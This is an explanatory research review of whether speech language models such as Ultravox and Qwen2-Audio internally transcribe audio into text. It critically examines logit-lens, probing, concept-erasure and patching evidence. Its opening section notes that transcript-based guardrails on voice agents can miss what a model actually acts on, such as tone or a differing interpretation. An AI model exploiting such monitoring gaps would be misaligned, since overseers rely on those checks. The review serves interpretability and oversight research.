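# Internal transcription in open audio language models, and whether closed voice models do the same

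## What was found in open audio models, and what is being asked about closed ones?

A speech language model is a neural network that takes in recorded speech and responds in text or speech. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, played one such model the words "The capital of the United Kingdom is" and inspected the numbers inside the network as it processed the recording. The numbers corresponded to units of sound near the input, to written English through most of the network, and to sound again near the output, since this model continues speech with speech. While the speaker was saying "Kingdom", the written English was first "king" and then the whole word. At the end of the prompt it was "London", a word the speaker never said.

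Nobody had asked the model for a transcript, and transcription was not one of its training tasks. The same thing happens with recordings of natural speech. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) reports that text also appears inside two open models of a different design, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. This is called latent transcription, which means that the text of the spoken words appears in a model's hidden states without any request to transcribe.

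All of these models are open, so anyone can download their weights (the numbers set during training) and examine what happens between input and output. The leading commercial voice systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, are closed. Customers send audio and get audio or text back. Billa could compare the answers of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with those of other systems, but could not look inside it. Researchers outside the companies therefore have to use indirect methods to investigate whether closed models also transcribe audio internally before answering.

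The answer matters because many tools for inspecting and monitoring AI systems work on text. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) points out that researchers developed the main tools for inspecting language models on text-only models. Those tools should carry over to voice models more easily if voice models also represent speech as text internally. Developers also use text to monitor deployed voice agents. OpenAI's developer guide, *Building Voice Agents*, describes guardrails that check a running transcript of the agent's speech and cut it off when it breaks a rule. For the user's speech, LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* documents a proxy that checks a transcript of each spoken turn while the audio goes on to OpenAI unchanged. A separate speech recogniser produces that transcript, and OpenAI's reference documentation warns that it may differ from the model's own interpretation. In *Inaccurate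 Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, a developer named Royi complained that session logs were partly gibberish although the voice model had followed the conversation. So even a model with a perfect internal transcript could act on different words from those its monitor checks. If the model also acts on tone of voice, a transcript monitor will miss whatever the tone conveyed.

### Layers and hidden states

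Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the vector at each position as a running total to which every layer adds:

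vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions, so the vector at "Kingdom" can reflect the "United" before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

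Each layer adds to the total, so information written at layer 5 can still be there at layer 20. This makes the middle of the network worth examining. It also creates the main difficulty in interpreting what is found there, because a hidden state can contain information from earlier layers that no later layer uses.

### How sound gets into a language model

Sound does not come divided into tokens. A recording is a series of air pressure measurements, far longer than a transcript of its words, in which the words, the speaker's voice and the background noise are all mixed together. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which an encoder condenses the waveform into a shorter sequence of representations and another component adapts these to the language model. Systems differ mainly in what the language model receives from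 the audio components.

In a *cascade*, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model reads it and replies, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud if the user wants to hear it. Errors can compound from stage to stage, each stage takes time, and the text model never receives the speaker's delivery, such as tone, emotion, accent and how old the voice sounds. However, OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this design, which it calls a "chained" pipeline, when a company wants to store the transcript or run policy checks on it before the text model responds.

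An *adapter-based model* joins a separately trained audio encoder to an existing text model through an adapter, a module that passes vectors from the encoder to the text model. Encoders often come from speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, or from networks trained on unlabelled audio. The adapter can be as simple as one matrix multiplication, but it often also has to shorten the sequence so that a second of speech takes up roughly as many positions as a second's worth of text. Ultravox is built this way on the text model Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2-Audio on Qwen2-7B. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes another example, in which a stack of transformer layers makes a frozen encoder's output "more text-like" for a Qwen2.5 model.

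A *speech-token model* treats sound as additional vocabulary. Its encoder assigns each short stretch of audio to one unit in a fixed codebook, and the language model reads and writes these units in the same sequence as text. The models that Sternberg and colleagues studied have a codebook of 500 units. Many speech-token models train on interleaved sequences, which switch between speech units and text within a sentence. For example, a sequence might give "the monkey climbed" as text, the next few words as speech units, and "tree" as text. Each word appears in only one form, so the model never gets a spoken phrase paired with its transcript and has to learn to continue a sentence across the switch.

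The choice of speech unit matters for later questions about tone of voice. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic units, which track the sounds of the language and drop much of what identifies the speaker, from codec units, which come from audio compression and preserve far more acoustic detail. The 500 units are phonetic, so some of the delivery may be lost before the language model receives the input. If such a model fails to respond to tone, we can infer little about its middle layers from that failure.

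*Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) makes the same distinction between continuous features and discrete speech tokens, though the distinction is not sharp. Arora and colleagues mention a model that feeds discrete units to an otherwise adapter-based system. They also use "adapter" more broadly, for any component that fits speech to the language model, even a simple table of vectors for the new tokens.

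### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The model transcribes internally" can mean at least three things.

1. **Readable:** someone with access to the hidden states can recover the spoken words from them.
2. **Used:** the model relies on that word information when it produces its answer.
3. **Text first:** the model turns the speech into text, and only then starts to reason, from the text alone.

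A cascade satisfies all three claims by construction. For the other two designs, each claim needs its own evidence, because evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. Hidden states might contain the words only as a by-product, while the model bases its answer on other information. The model could also use the words together with the pitch of the voice. The words would then be readable and used, but the text-first claim would be false.

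Billa makes a related distinction between text that is present, sufficient and necessary. Text is present if it can be read out of the model. Sufficiency and necessity are two ways of testing whether the model uses the text, and text can pass one test and fail the other. To test sufficiency, Billa read the text out of Ultravox's late hidden states and gave it to a separate copy of the same text model. The copy agreed closely with Ultravox on sorting news stories by topic, where a few keywords are enough, but poorly on sentiment and commonsense questions. To test necessity, Billa deleted the text information inside the model, and performance collapsed. Based on such results, Billa describes an "implicit transcription stage", which leans towards the text-first claim.

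The London example, in which the words appear before the answer, supports the text-first account less than it seems to. Sternberg and colleagues looked for a consistent order of transcription followed by prediction across their dataset and did not find one. They suggest that the two may overlap. They also state that their methods show what is accessible in the hidden states but cannot show that the model uses it.

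The difference between the last two claims matters most for monitoring. Unless the text-first claim holds, even an ideal transcript taken from inside the model would leave out some of the information in the speech that the model acts on.

### Four ways of looking inside

**The logit lens** takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and treats it as if it came from the final layer. If h is the hidden state and W is the model's output matrix, the lens computes softmax(W·h), usually after rescaling h, and lists the most probable tokens. It needs no training, and it produced the readings of "king" and "London" above.

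The method assumes that middle layers store information in the format that the output matrix expects, and Barez and colleagues stress that they may not. Failing to find a word is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing. Finding one shows that the word is recoverable, but not whether the model uses it. Sternberg and colleagues usually count a word as recovered if it ranks among the ten most probable tokens at any position within the spoken word and at any layer. Many matches could occur by chance under this criterion, so they run the same count on unrelated words of similar frequency, which score much lower.

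Many tests give an audio model a recording together with a written question and a list of possible answers, so the lens may pick up the written text instead of the sound. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) addresses this by swapping the recording while keeping the written prompt the same. Only results that change with the recording can be attributed to it. The London prompt avoids this problem because it was entirely spoken.

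A **probe** is a small classifier trained to recover some property from a model's hidden states. A researcher collects many hidden states with known labels, such as the word being spoken at that moment, fits the classifier to them, and tests it on new examples. Probes can find information that is not in the output format, including properties that no single token names. Billa trained probes to recover the pitch and loudness of the voice as well as the text.

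A probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. A flexible enough classifier can find patterns almost anywhere, so good practice is to keep the probe simple and to train a second one on randomly assigned labels. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, is the part of the result that can be credited to the model. Even a large gap shows only that the information can be read from the model's hidden states, not that the model uses it. *Represented but Ignored*, as its title suggests, covers this situation in audio models whose hidden states represent prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) but whose answers underuse it.

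**Concept erasure** goes a step further and interferes with the model. If a probe finds that a property lies along a direction w in the space of hidden states, the researcher can remove that component:

new h = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The model then continues from the altered state. If it gets worse at the task, the removed information probably mattered. Billa used a refined version called LEACE and applied it at nine layers at once, so that the model could not recover the text from a layer where it had not been erased.

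Erasure results can be misleading. Performance may stay the same even if the model normally uses the erased information, because the model may hold a second copy or have another way to reach the answer. Performance may also collapse because the erased directions carried something else that the model needs to answer at all. A sensible control is to erase the same number of random directions and compare the drop in performance.

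**Activation patching** copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher could record a prompt about the capital of France and another about the capital of the United Kingdom, then copy the hidden states for the country's name from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from London to Paris, the copied states carried information that the model uses to choose its answer. Patching tests whether information is enough to change the outcome, while erasure tests whether the model can do without it. The researcher has to choose which layer and positions to copy, and a negative result may only mean that the choice was wrong.

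Patching alone does not establish the text-first claim either, because the states that changed the answer might encode the concept of France rather than the written word "France".

All four methods require access to the model's hidden states, and the last two also require changing them while the model is running. Customers of a closed voice service can't read or change these states.

### What "native" can mean

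Vendors of closed systems often describe them as "native", a word with at least five possible senses. OpenAI's reference documentation says that its Realtime models "accept audio natively", and that this is why the transcript of the user's speech has to come from a separate recogniser. Saboo and Akil (2025) announce the general release of a Google voice service that runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, and present it as a move from multi-stage voice systems to a single architecture. Both statements describe how the product is put together, which does not settle how the model came to understand speech.

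| Sense | "Native" means | A system that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No separate recogniser at the interface | A cascade of Whisper and Llama |
| 2 | One network trained end to end | The frozen-encoder model in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* |
| 3 | Audio present from the start of pretraining | Moshi, whose language model learned from text before any speech |
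| 4 | No text initialisation | TWIST, which trains on speech but starts from the text model OPT |
| 5 | No text in training at all | The random-start models of Sternberg and colleagues, which train on text as well as speech |

Pretraining, in sense 3, is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of data. Text initialisation, in sense 4, means starting audio training from the weights of a trained text model. Senses 3 and 4 usually go together, but a developer could include audio from the first step of a large training run and still start that run from a text model's weights. TWIST shows that the senses can also diverge. Its speech training uses only speech, which would seem to make it fully native, but it starts with what OPT learned from text.

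Ultravox is native in sense 1 because it takes audio directly, without a transcript from a recogniser, but Billa found latent transcription in it and in other models. A buyer therefore cannot tell from sense 1 whether text forms inside a model. The phrase "end to end" is also ambiguous. Billa applies it to every model in the study that accepts audio and returns text, including those built on existing text models, whereas sense 2 requires that training adjust the whole network together.

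Only sense 5 rules out latent transcription entirely, because a model that was never trained on written words has none to produce. GSLM, an early model trained on unlabelled speech, fits this sense. It might still form something like a concept of each spoken word, but the logit lens would have no text vocabulary to express it in. Arora and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have not released details of how GPT-4o and Gemini are configured or trained, so the most important senses are the hardest to check for these models.

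### Two explanations to test

One explanation for latent transcription is that it comes from the adapter. Developers commonly train an adapter-based model by showing a text model the transcript of a recording, saving its reply, and then training the speech version to give the same reply to the audio. Other methods directly train the speech vectors to be close to the vectors for the words in the transcript. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) observes that across such designs, the training signal links speech to text by using a transcript or a text model's behaviour as the target. If this fully explains latent transcription, it is a by-product of adding audio input to a text model, and a closed model that takes in sound some other way may not do it.

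The other explanation is that these models were trained on too little audio. Far more training data is available as text than as speech, so most of a voice model's knowledge of the world probably comes from text. Converting speech to text would then be the easiest way to use that knowledge. If this explanation is right, the text stage should fade as developers train on more audio.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about closed models. If adapters are responsible for the text stage, a large company could avoid it by choosing another design. If scarcity of audio is responsible, models should rely less on the text stage as they train on more audio, and those from the companies with the most audio should rely on it least.

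The London example is hard to explain by the adapter alone, because that model reads speech tokens and has no separately trained adapter. But it started as a text model, and when Sternberg and colleagues trained similar models from random weights, the transcription signal was weak. Text initialisation is therefore a third possible cause. It also complicates the argument from scarce audio, since a text stage that comes from initialisation might persist through extensive audio training.

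## How strong is the evidence that adapter-based models form an internal transcript?

The most detailed evidence concerns Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, two open models that pass the output of a Whisper audio encoder to a text language model. Billa compared their answers with those of real cascades, read text out of their hidden states, and deleted text information while the models ran. The results are good evidence that Ultravox answers from much the same word information as a cascade. They are much weaker evidence that either model first writes a transcript and then reasons from it. The deletion experiment had the most dramatic result but is the hardest to interpret.

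### The cascade equivalence hypothesis

Billa starts from behaviour. Let A be a recording, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to a question about it. The mutual information I(A;Y) measures how much the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer, and I(T;Y) does the same for the transcript. The difference is what Billa calls the acoustic surplus:

acoustic surplus = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

The surplus is close to zero for the topic of a news story, because the words are enough to identify it. It may be large for sarcasm, since a speaker can say the same sentence sincerely or mockingly. The cascade equivalence hypothesis is that when the surplus is near zero, a speech model and a cascade with the same text model should give the same answer to each question, even when it is wrong.

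This prediction could easily fail, so it is worth testing. High agreement supports the claim that the model uses the words, but it leaves open whether the model converts them to text first. Any process that gives the same word information to the same text model should lead to similar answers, whether or not the words ever become written tokens.

### Do the models answer like cascades?

A speech model and a cascade that contain different text models may disagree because one text model reasons better, not because they handle sound differently. Billa therefore built "matched" cascades, which pass Whisper's transcript to the same text model (the backbone) that the speech model contains. The cascade matched to Ultravox used Llama-3.1-8B, and the one matched to Qwen2-Audio used Qwen2-7B.

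Three of the tasks can be done from the words alone: AG News (sorting news stories into four topics), SST-2 (deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions with five options). A speech synthesiser read these items aloud in six voices. Two other tasks, on emotion and sarcasm, used real clips from television shows.

To score agreement, Billa used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If p is the share of items on which two systems agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

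κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Ultravox and its matched cascade had a κ, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.93 on AG News, 0.78 on CommonsenseQA and 0.75 on SST-2. For comparison, suppose two systems sort 1,000 stories into four topics and agree on 950 of them. If each uses the four labels equally often, they would agree on about 250 by chance, so κ = (0.95 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.93.

However, kappa does not correct for agreement that arises because both systems are usually right. Two systems that each sort 84% of stories correctly, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 71% and score about 0.62. On a balanced two-way task, two systems that are each right 85% of the time, again with unrelated errors, would score 0.49. Ultravox is well above both levels. For an upper limit, Billa compared two cascades that used the same text model, one with a large version of Whisper and the other with a small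 version. They scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Ultravox reaches this range on topics but falls below it on the other two tasks.

Matching the text backbone made a large difference. On CommonsenseQA, Ultravox scored 0.78 against a cascade with the same backbone but 0.65 against one with a different backbone. Without the matched cascade, this gap would have looked like an effect of how Ultravox processes sound.

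Ultravox and its matched cascade also tend to make the same mistakes. When both misfiled a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong topics would give 33%, but some wrong topics are much more plausible than others. For example, both systems filed a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft under business instead of technology, as many people would. Mismatched cascades are therefore a better comparison, and their overlap was consistently lower. Billa reports that the transcription was correct in 81% of the shared errors on news, so most of these errors came from the text model. Others came from mishearing, as when both systems wrongly answered a question about a "mountie", which came out as "Amante" and so lost the clue that pointed to Canada. A shared mishearing is not surprising, since both systems process audio with a version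 of Whisper.

Ultravox's training makes all of this weaker evidence for an internal transcript. According to Fixie.ai's *Model Card for Ultravox*, the developers froze the text model and trained the adapter and the audio encoder so that Ultravox's output scores would match those of the text model reading text. The training therefore rewarded something close to agreement with a cascade. That agreement shows that the training worked, but it would also appear if the adapter had learned to steer Llama using something unlike a transcript.

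The agreement also has limits. When Billa added a babble of background voices as loud as the speaker, the end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 percentage points on sentiment and commonsense questions. The cascade with the large Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the word-based tasks.

### Is Qwen2-Audio really different?

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade. Its kappa ranged from 0.85 on news topics to 0.54 on sentiment, and the sentiment score is barely higher than two competent systems with unrelated errors would produce. Billa concludes that the model "genuinely diverges" and attributes this to its architecture, describing it as a cross-attention model. In this design, the text model has additional layers that attend to the audio encoder's output as a separate stream.

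The developers, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), describe a simpler design in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*. It pairs a Whisper-large-v3 encoder with a language model and uses a pooling layer to shorten the audio sequence until each position covers about 40 milliseconds. They train the model to predict the next text token from the audio and the preceding text, and mention no cross-attention. There is also none in the *qwen2 audio* source code in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The code passes the encoder's output through a projector and puts the resulting vectors into the prompt in place of placeholder tokens. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, a second paper on the same two models, calls the adapter "linear". Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox therefore have the same general design, and cross-attention cannot explain why they behave differently.

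There is also doubt about whether Billa's matched cascade used the same language model as Qwen2-Audio. The cascade used Qwen2-7B, but Chu and colleagues name Qwen2-Audio's backbone as the older Qwen-7B. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers for Qwen2-7B. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) lists 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers for the older 7B model. Billa's readings from Qwen2-Audio support Chu and colleagues, because they include layer 31, which Qwen2-7B does not have, and Billa gives the size of the hidden states as roughly 4,096. The vLLM code loads the language model through a class named after Qwen2, but the class name does not settle the question because the code takes the dimensions from a separate configuration file.

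If the backbone was the older model, Qwen2-Audio's low kappa may come from the confound that Billa designed the matched comparison to remove. The scores fit this explanation, since switching to the supposedly matched cascade lowered kappa on sentiment from 0.62 to 0.54, whereas matching raised Ultravox's scores. Chu and colleagues also list the language model's parameters as trainable, so the text model inside Qwen2-Audio may differ from any public text-only version. The Qwen2-Audio comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's internal processing resembles a cascade.

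### Where does the text appear?

Billa looked for a transcript directly by applying the logit lens to 1,000 recordings and taking the most probable token at each position. The score is the fraction of these tokens that appear anywhere in the reference transcript.

| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
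| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| 28 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 |

At best, about a third of the tokens from Ultravox and under a quarter of those from Qwen2-Audio match what the speaker said. Ultravox's output is often recognisable, while Qwen2-Audio's is fragmentary and mixes languages. The score ignores word order, so common words such as "the" can match by accident. Scoring each decoded text against the transcript of a different recording would show how often this happens. The two columns are not fully comparable, because Billa decoded only the audio positions in Ultravox but every position, including the written prompt, in Qwen2-Audio.

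In Ultravox, almost no text appears before layer 20, and the score doubles between layers 28 and 31, at the very end of the network. This timing fits poorly with the text-first account. If the model transcribed the speech and then reasoned about the transcript, the text should appear early and leave most of the layers for reasoning.

The layer at which the text appears matters because Ultravox generates its answer at positions after the recording, and in each layer, attention lets those positions read what the previous layer left at the audio positions. The text is clearest at layer 31, where the model has almost no opportunity to use it because one layer or none remains, depending on how one counts. Later layers could use what is present at layers 20 to 28, but the score there is only 0.08 to 0.17.

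The text decoded from the last layers may be made up of next-token predictions rather than a transcript. A language model's last layers prepare a prediction of the next token, and Ultravox contains an unmodified Llama, which makes these predictions at every position, including the audio ones. One of Billa's examples fits this reading. The speaker mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", but the decoded text was "the House of Commons in July". "In July" is a reasonable guess at how the phrase might continue, but it doesn't match the date the speaker gave.

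*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) shows the same thing more clearly in full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time. The logit lens often gives the user's next word while the user is still saying the current one. At "pros" it gives "and", and at the following "and" it gives "con" and "cons", just before the user says "cons". A score that ignores order counts such predictions as transcription. A model can only predict well if it has taken in the preceding words, so the predictions show that word information is present, but not that the model keeps a written record of it.

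The near-zero scores in early layers are only weak evidence against an internal transcript, because the lens works poorly there. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between scripts, limits its lens analysis to the last ten layers for this reason.

Billa also trained a linear classifier to predict the transcript letter by letter from the hidden states. In Ultravox it recovered 3% of characters at layer 0, none at layer 8 and 20% at layer 31. In Qwen2-Audio it recovered 50% at layer 0 and 29% at layer 31, so the spelling became harder to recover just as the lens began to find whole words. This pattern would make sense if the encoder outputs something close to spelling or pronunciation, which the text model then converts into words.

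The probe is crude, though. It recovered only 26% of characters from the last layer of Whisper's encoder, even though Whisper is a speech recogniser. The probe can also output at most one character per position, so it does badly when a position covers enough sound for several letters. If Ultravox's adapter compresses speech more than Qwen2-Audio's, some of the difference between the models comes from the compression.

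Billa also notes that Ultravox, the model with the stronger lens signal, agrees more with its cascade. With only two models, the two measurements would match like this half the time by chance.

### Is the decoded text enough to answer from?

In Billa's sufficiency test, a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B answered from the text decoded from layer 31. The table compares the copy's answers with Ultravox's.

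| Task | κ, decoded text vs Ultravox | κ, Whisper cascade vs Ultravox | Accuracy from decoded text | Ultravox's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.94 | 0.93 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.74 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense | 0.25 | 0.80 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion | 0.15 | 0.56 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

The topic result is impressive given how poor the text is. It also rules out one trivial explanation, that layer 31 holds Ultravox's final answer, because agreement would then be high on every task. But almost any representation of the story that preserved keywords such as "football" or "stocks" would pass this test.

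On sentiment, the copy does no better than a coin toss, while Ultravox is right 84% of the time, so Ultravox must have had information that the decoded text lacks. Billa suggests that noisy decoding loses negations and intensifiers, and a lost "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. In that case, a fuller transcript may exist inside Ultravox, and the lens recovers only part of it. It is equally possible that Ultravox holds the meaning in a form that never becomes a string of words. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that Ultravox doesn't answer from the text recoverable from layer 31, except perhaps where keywords suffice.

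### What happens when the text is deleted?

Billa's strongest claim is that text representations are causally necessary. The evidence for this comes from concept erasure, a method that goes back to work such as *Amnesic Probing* (2020).

LEACE, the version that Billa used, hides a property from all linear classifiers by making the average hidden state the same for every class. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when these averages are equal.

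Take two classes, such as recordings that begin with "yes" and recordings that begin with "no". Let μ₁ and μ₂ be their average hidden states, μ the overall average, and δ = μ₁ − μ₂. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates of the hidden states vary together. For two classes, the LEACE formula reduces to:

new h = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

If the classes are equally common, μ₁ lies δ/2 away from μ. Putting μ₁ in place of h makes the bracket equal to 1/2, so the formula subtracts δ/2 and moves the average exactly onto μ. The other average arrives at the same point from the opposite side. Including Σ⁻¹ takes account of correlations between coordinates and makes this the smallest edit, on average, that does the job. For any number of classes the formula is

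new h = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the class labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Billa fitted several erasers and applied each at nine layers at once. The "text" eraser targeted the first word of the recording, with 159 labels. Others targeted the sequence of letters, the overall letter counts, or pitch and loudness. A control removed 159 random directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Ultravox before the slash and Qwen2-Audio after it.

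| What was removed | Directions | News topic (guessing: 25) | Sentiment (guessing: 50) | Commonsense (guessing: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 / 80.6 | 86.1 / 83.0 | 70.4 / 63.6 |
| First word ("text") | 159 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Letter sequence | 49 | 9.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 |
| Letter counts | 48 | 5.9 / 20.1 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 19.6 / 6.5 |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0 / 75.1 | 70.4 / 79.1 | 50.8 / 57.1 |
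| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 51.0 |

The collapse to zero does not confirm that the models need the text, though Billa reads it that way. A model that could still answer but could no longer tell what the speaker had said would get about half of the sentiment questions right by guessing. To get every one wrong while giving valid answers, it would have to identify the right answer and choose the other. The models probably stopped giving valid answers, perhaps producing gibberish or nothing. If so, the experiment shows that the erasure broke their ability to respond, but accuracy can't show whether they also lost the words of the recording.

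A plausible reason for such a breakdown is that Billa applied the erasers at every step, including while the model was writing its answer. The erasers removed directions that distinguish words from one another, and a model needs to represent the word "positive" to write it. The same treatment might well stop a text-only model from answering, even if it had read a perfect transcript.

Billa's settings add to the concern. The full LEACE formula keeps the average hidden state unchanged. Billa switched this correction off because the average came from audio positions and made the model collapse when applied to the text it was generating. This was a reasonable repair, but it means the edit is no longer the smallest possible. The collapse also shows that the setup could break a model for reasons unrelated to the spoken words. *LEACE* also recommends fitting erasers one layer at a time, each on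 the states left by the previous erasure, because an edit at one layer changes everything after it. Billa describes computing erasers at each layer and applying them together, without this refitting.

The earlier *LEACE* experiments removed part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from every layer of several text-only language models. The prediction error of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 achievable from token frequencies alone. Billa's erasure similarly left speech models worse than guessing.

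#### What the random control rules out

Removing 159 random directions at nine layers lowered Ultravox's score by only four points on news topics and less than two on sentiment. The damage from the text eraser therefore depends on which directions it removes, not only on how many.

The control does not show that the deleted directions are special because they hold the transcript. Random directions in a space of about 4,096 dimensions mostly miss whatever the network relies on, so deleting the same number of them is a milder intervention. In Billa's second paper, the 11 directions most characteristic of speech as opposed to text held 63.6% of the variation at the output of Ultravox's adapter, against 2.8% for 11 random directions. In Qwen2-Audio, five such directions held 97.6%, against 0.1% for five random ones.

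How much of the variation a direction accounts for is not a reliable measure of its importance either. Removing those five speech-specific directions from Qwen2-Audio slightly improved its predictions, while removing five text-like directions, which account for only 1.8% of the variation, increased its error by 1.0%. This is better evidence that text-like directions matter than the collapse is, because the model was still working when Billa measured the effect. But the effect is far smaller, and it did not appear in Ultravox, where removing 11 text-like directions from the adapter output reduced the error by 0.3%.

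A large drop in performance after an erasure does not prove that the model was using the property the erasure targeted, as the pitch-and-loudness condition shows. Erasing just two directions lowered Ultravox's score on commonsense questions by almost 20 points, even though those questions do not depend on delivery, while erasing 159 random directions lowered it by 12. Text remained as decodable as before, so the loss did not come from damage to the transcript. Billa suspects that the probe picked up artefacts of synthetic speech.

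A second control, restoring the erased information, would also help. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) pairs this test with the random deletion. If performance recovers, the model failed because it lacked that information; otherwise, the erasure damaged something else. For a speech model, a researcher could erase the information only at the audio positions, supply the transcript in writing, and report how many answers were valid. If the model failed with the audio alone but recovered with the written transcript, that would be much stronger evidence that it needs the erased information than the collapse to zero is.

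### Does anything besides the words get through?

A real cascade discards the speaker's delivery before the text model runs, but Ultravox retains some of it. According to Billa, a probe can identify the speaker from the final layer 22 times more often than chance, although the text model strengthens word information and weakens speaker information across its layers.

Ultravox makes little use of the emotional information that remains. When asked to choose among six emotions in acted recordings, it was right 17.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Billa then trained a small set of additional weights inside the text model on this task, leaving the encoder and adapter unchanged, and accuracy rose to 61.8%. The emotional information was therefore already reaching the text model, which had not learned to use it.

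This counts against the version of the text-first claim in which everything has to pass through a transcript. Ultravox may behave as though it had only the words, but that behaviour comes from its training, and further training can change it. In a cascade, further training of the text model could not recover a tone of voice that the recogniser had discarded.

Erasing pitch and loudness reduced Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on emotion by 18 points, but random erasure reduced it by 24. The result therefore does not support Billa's belief that the model may already use some of this information. Billa separately warns that the emotion results seem fragile under any disturbance.

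### What does the adapter pass on?

If the adapter's output were already a transcript, the text model would not have to build one. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) examined the adapter output of three open models: Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, which both use a Whisper encoder, and Phi-4-Multimodal, which has its own. For each adapter output vector, they found the closest token in the text model's input vocabulary. They then compared the tokens for each spoken word with the word itself, using recordings in 12 languages.

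They checked for an exact match first, then for a translation, then for a word with a related meaning. If all of these failed, they checked whether the tokens, read aloud, contained more than half of the word's sounds in the right order.

Most of the closest tokens were English whatever the speaker's language, though Qwen2-Audio also produced many Chinese ones. In the two models with Whisper encoders, the tokens tended to match the spoken word's meaning. For a French sentence meaning "he died in Osaka on Tuesday", the closest tokens included "him", "die" and "Sunday" (the wrong day of the week). Phi-4-Multimodal tended to spell out the sound with pieces of English. For the French word "mari" (husband), the tokens included "aris" and "ari", and for the Italian "desiderio" (desire) they began with "desider".

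Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training explains the difference. OpenAI trained Whisper to translate speech into English as well as to transcribe it, whereas the Phi-4 encoder was trained only to transcribe. This is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only the encoder's training.

Neither pattern is a transcript in the ordinary sense. Exact matches occur, more often in Qwen2-Audio than in SALMONN, but the method accounted for at most half of the words in any model, even with a generous test for similar sounds. The remaining words had no meaningful relation to their closest tokens. Those failures may reflect a limit of the method, since a vector can encode a word without being close to that word's entry in the vocabulary.

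Probes support that possibility. In Qwen2-Audio, a linear classifier identified the spoken word 78.3% of the time from the encoder output and 69.7% of the time from the adapter output. In Phi-4-Multimodal, accuracy instead rose from 12.3% before the adapter to 32.3% after it. Qwen2-Audio therefore does most of the work of telling words apart before the speech reaches its text model, although the logit lens shows almost no text in that model until layer 20.

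## Does the internal transcript come from the adapter or from text pretraining?

Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio can't be used to separate the two explanations, because each combines an adapter with a pretrained text model. Sternberg and colleagues studied speech-token models that have no adapter and could still read the spoken words as text in the middle of the network, so latent transcription does not require an adapter. When they varied the training, the effect was strong only in models that started from a text model's weights and also trained on a moderate share of interleaved speech and text. This second finding is less certain because it comes from a few small training runs and one readout method.

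### How these models learn to handle speech

Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) built the main model in the study by continuing to train the text model Llama-3.2-3B on speech (*Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*). Its 500 speech units come from clustering the output of HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled audio. The language model is trained only to predict the next token, whether a speech unit or a piece of text.

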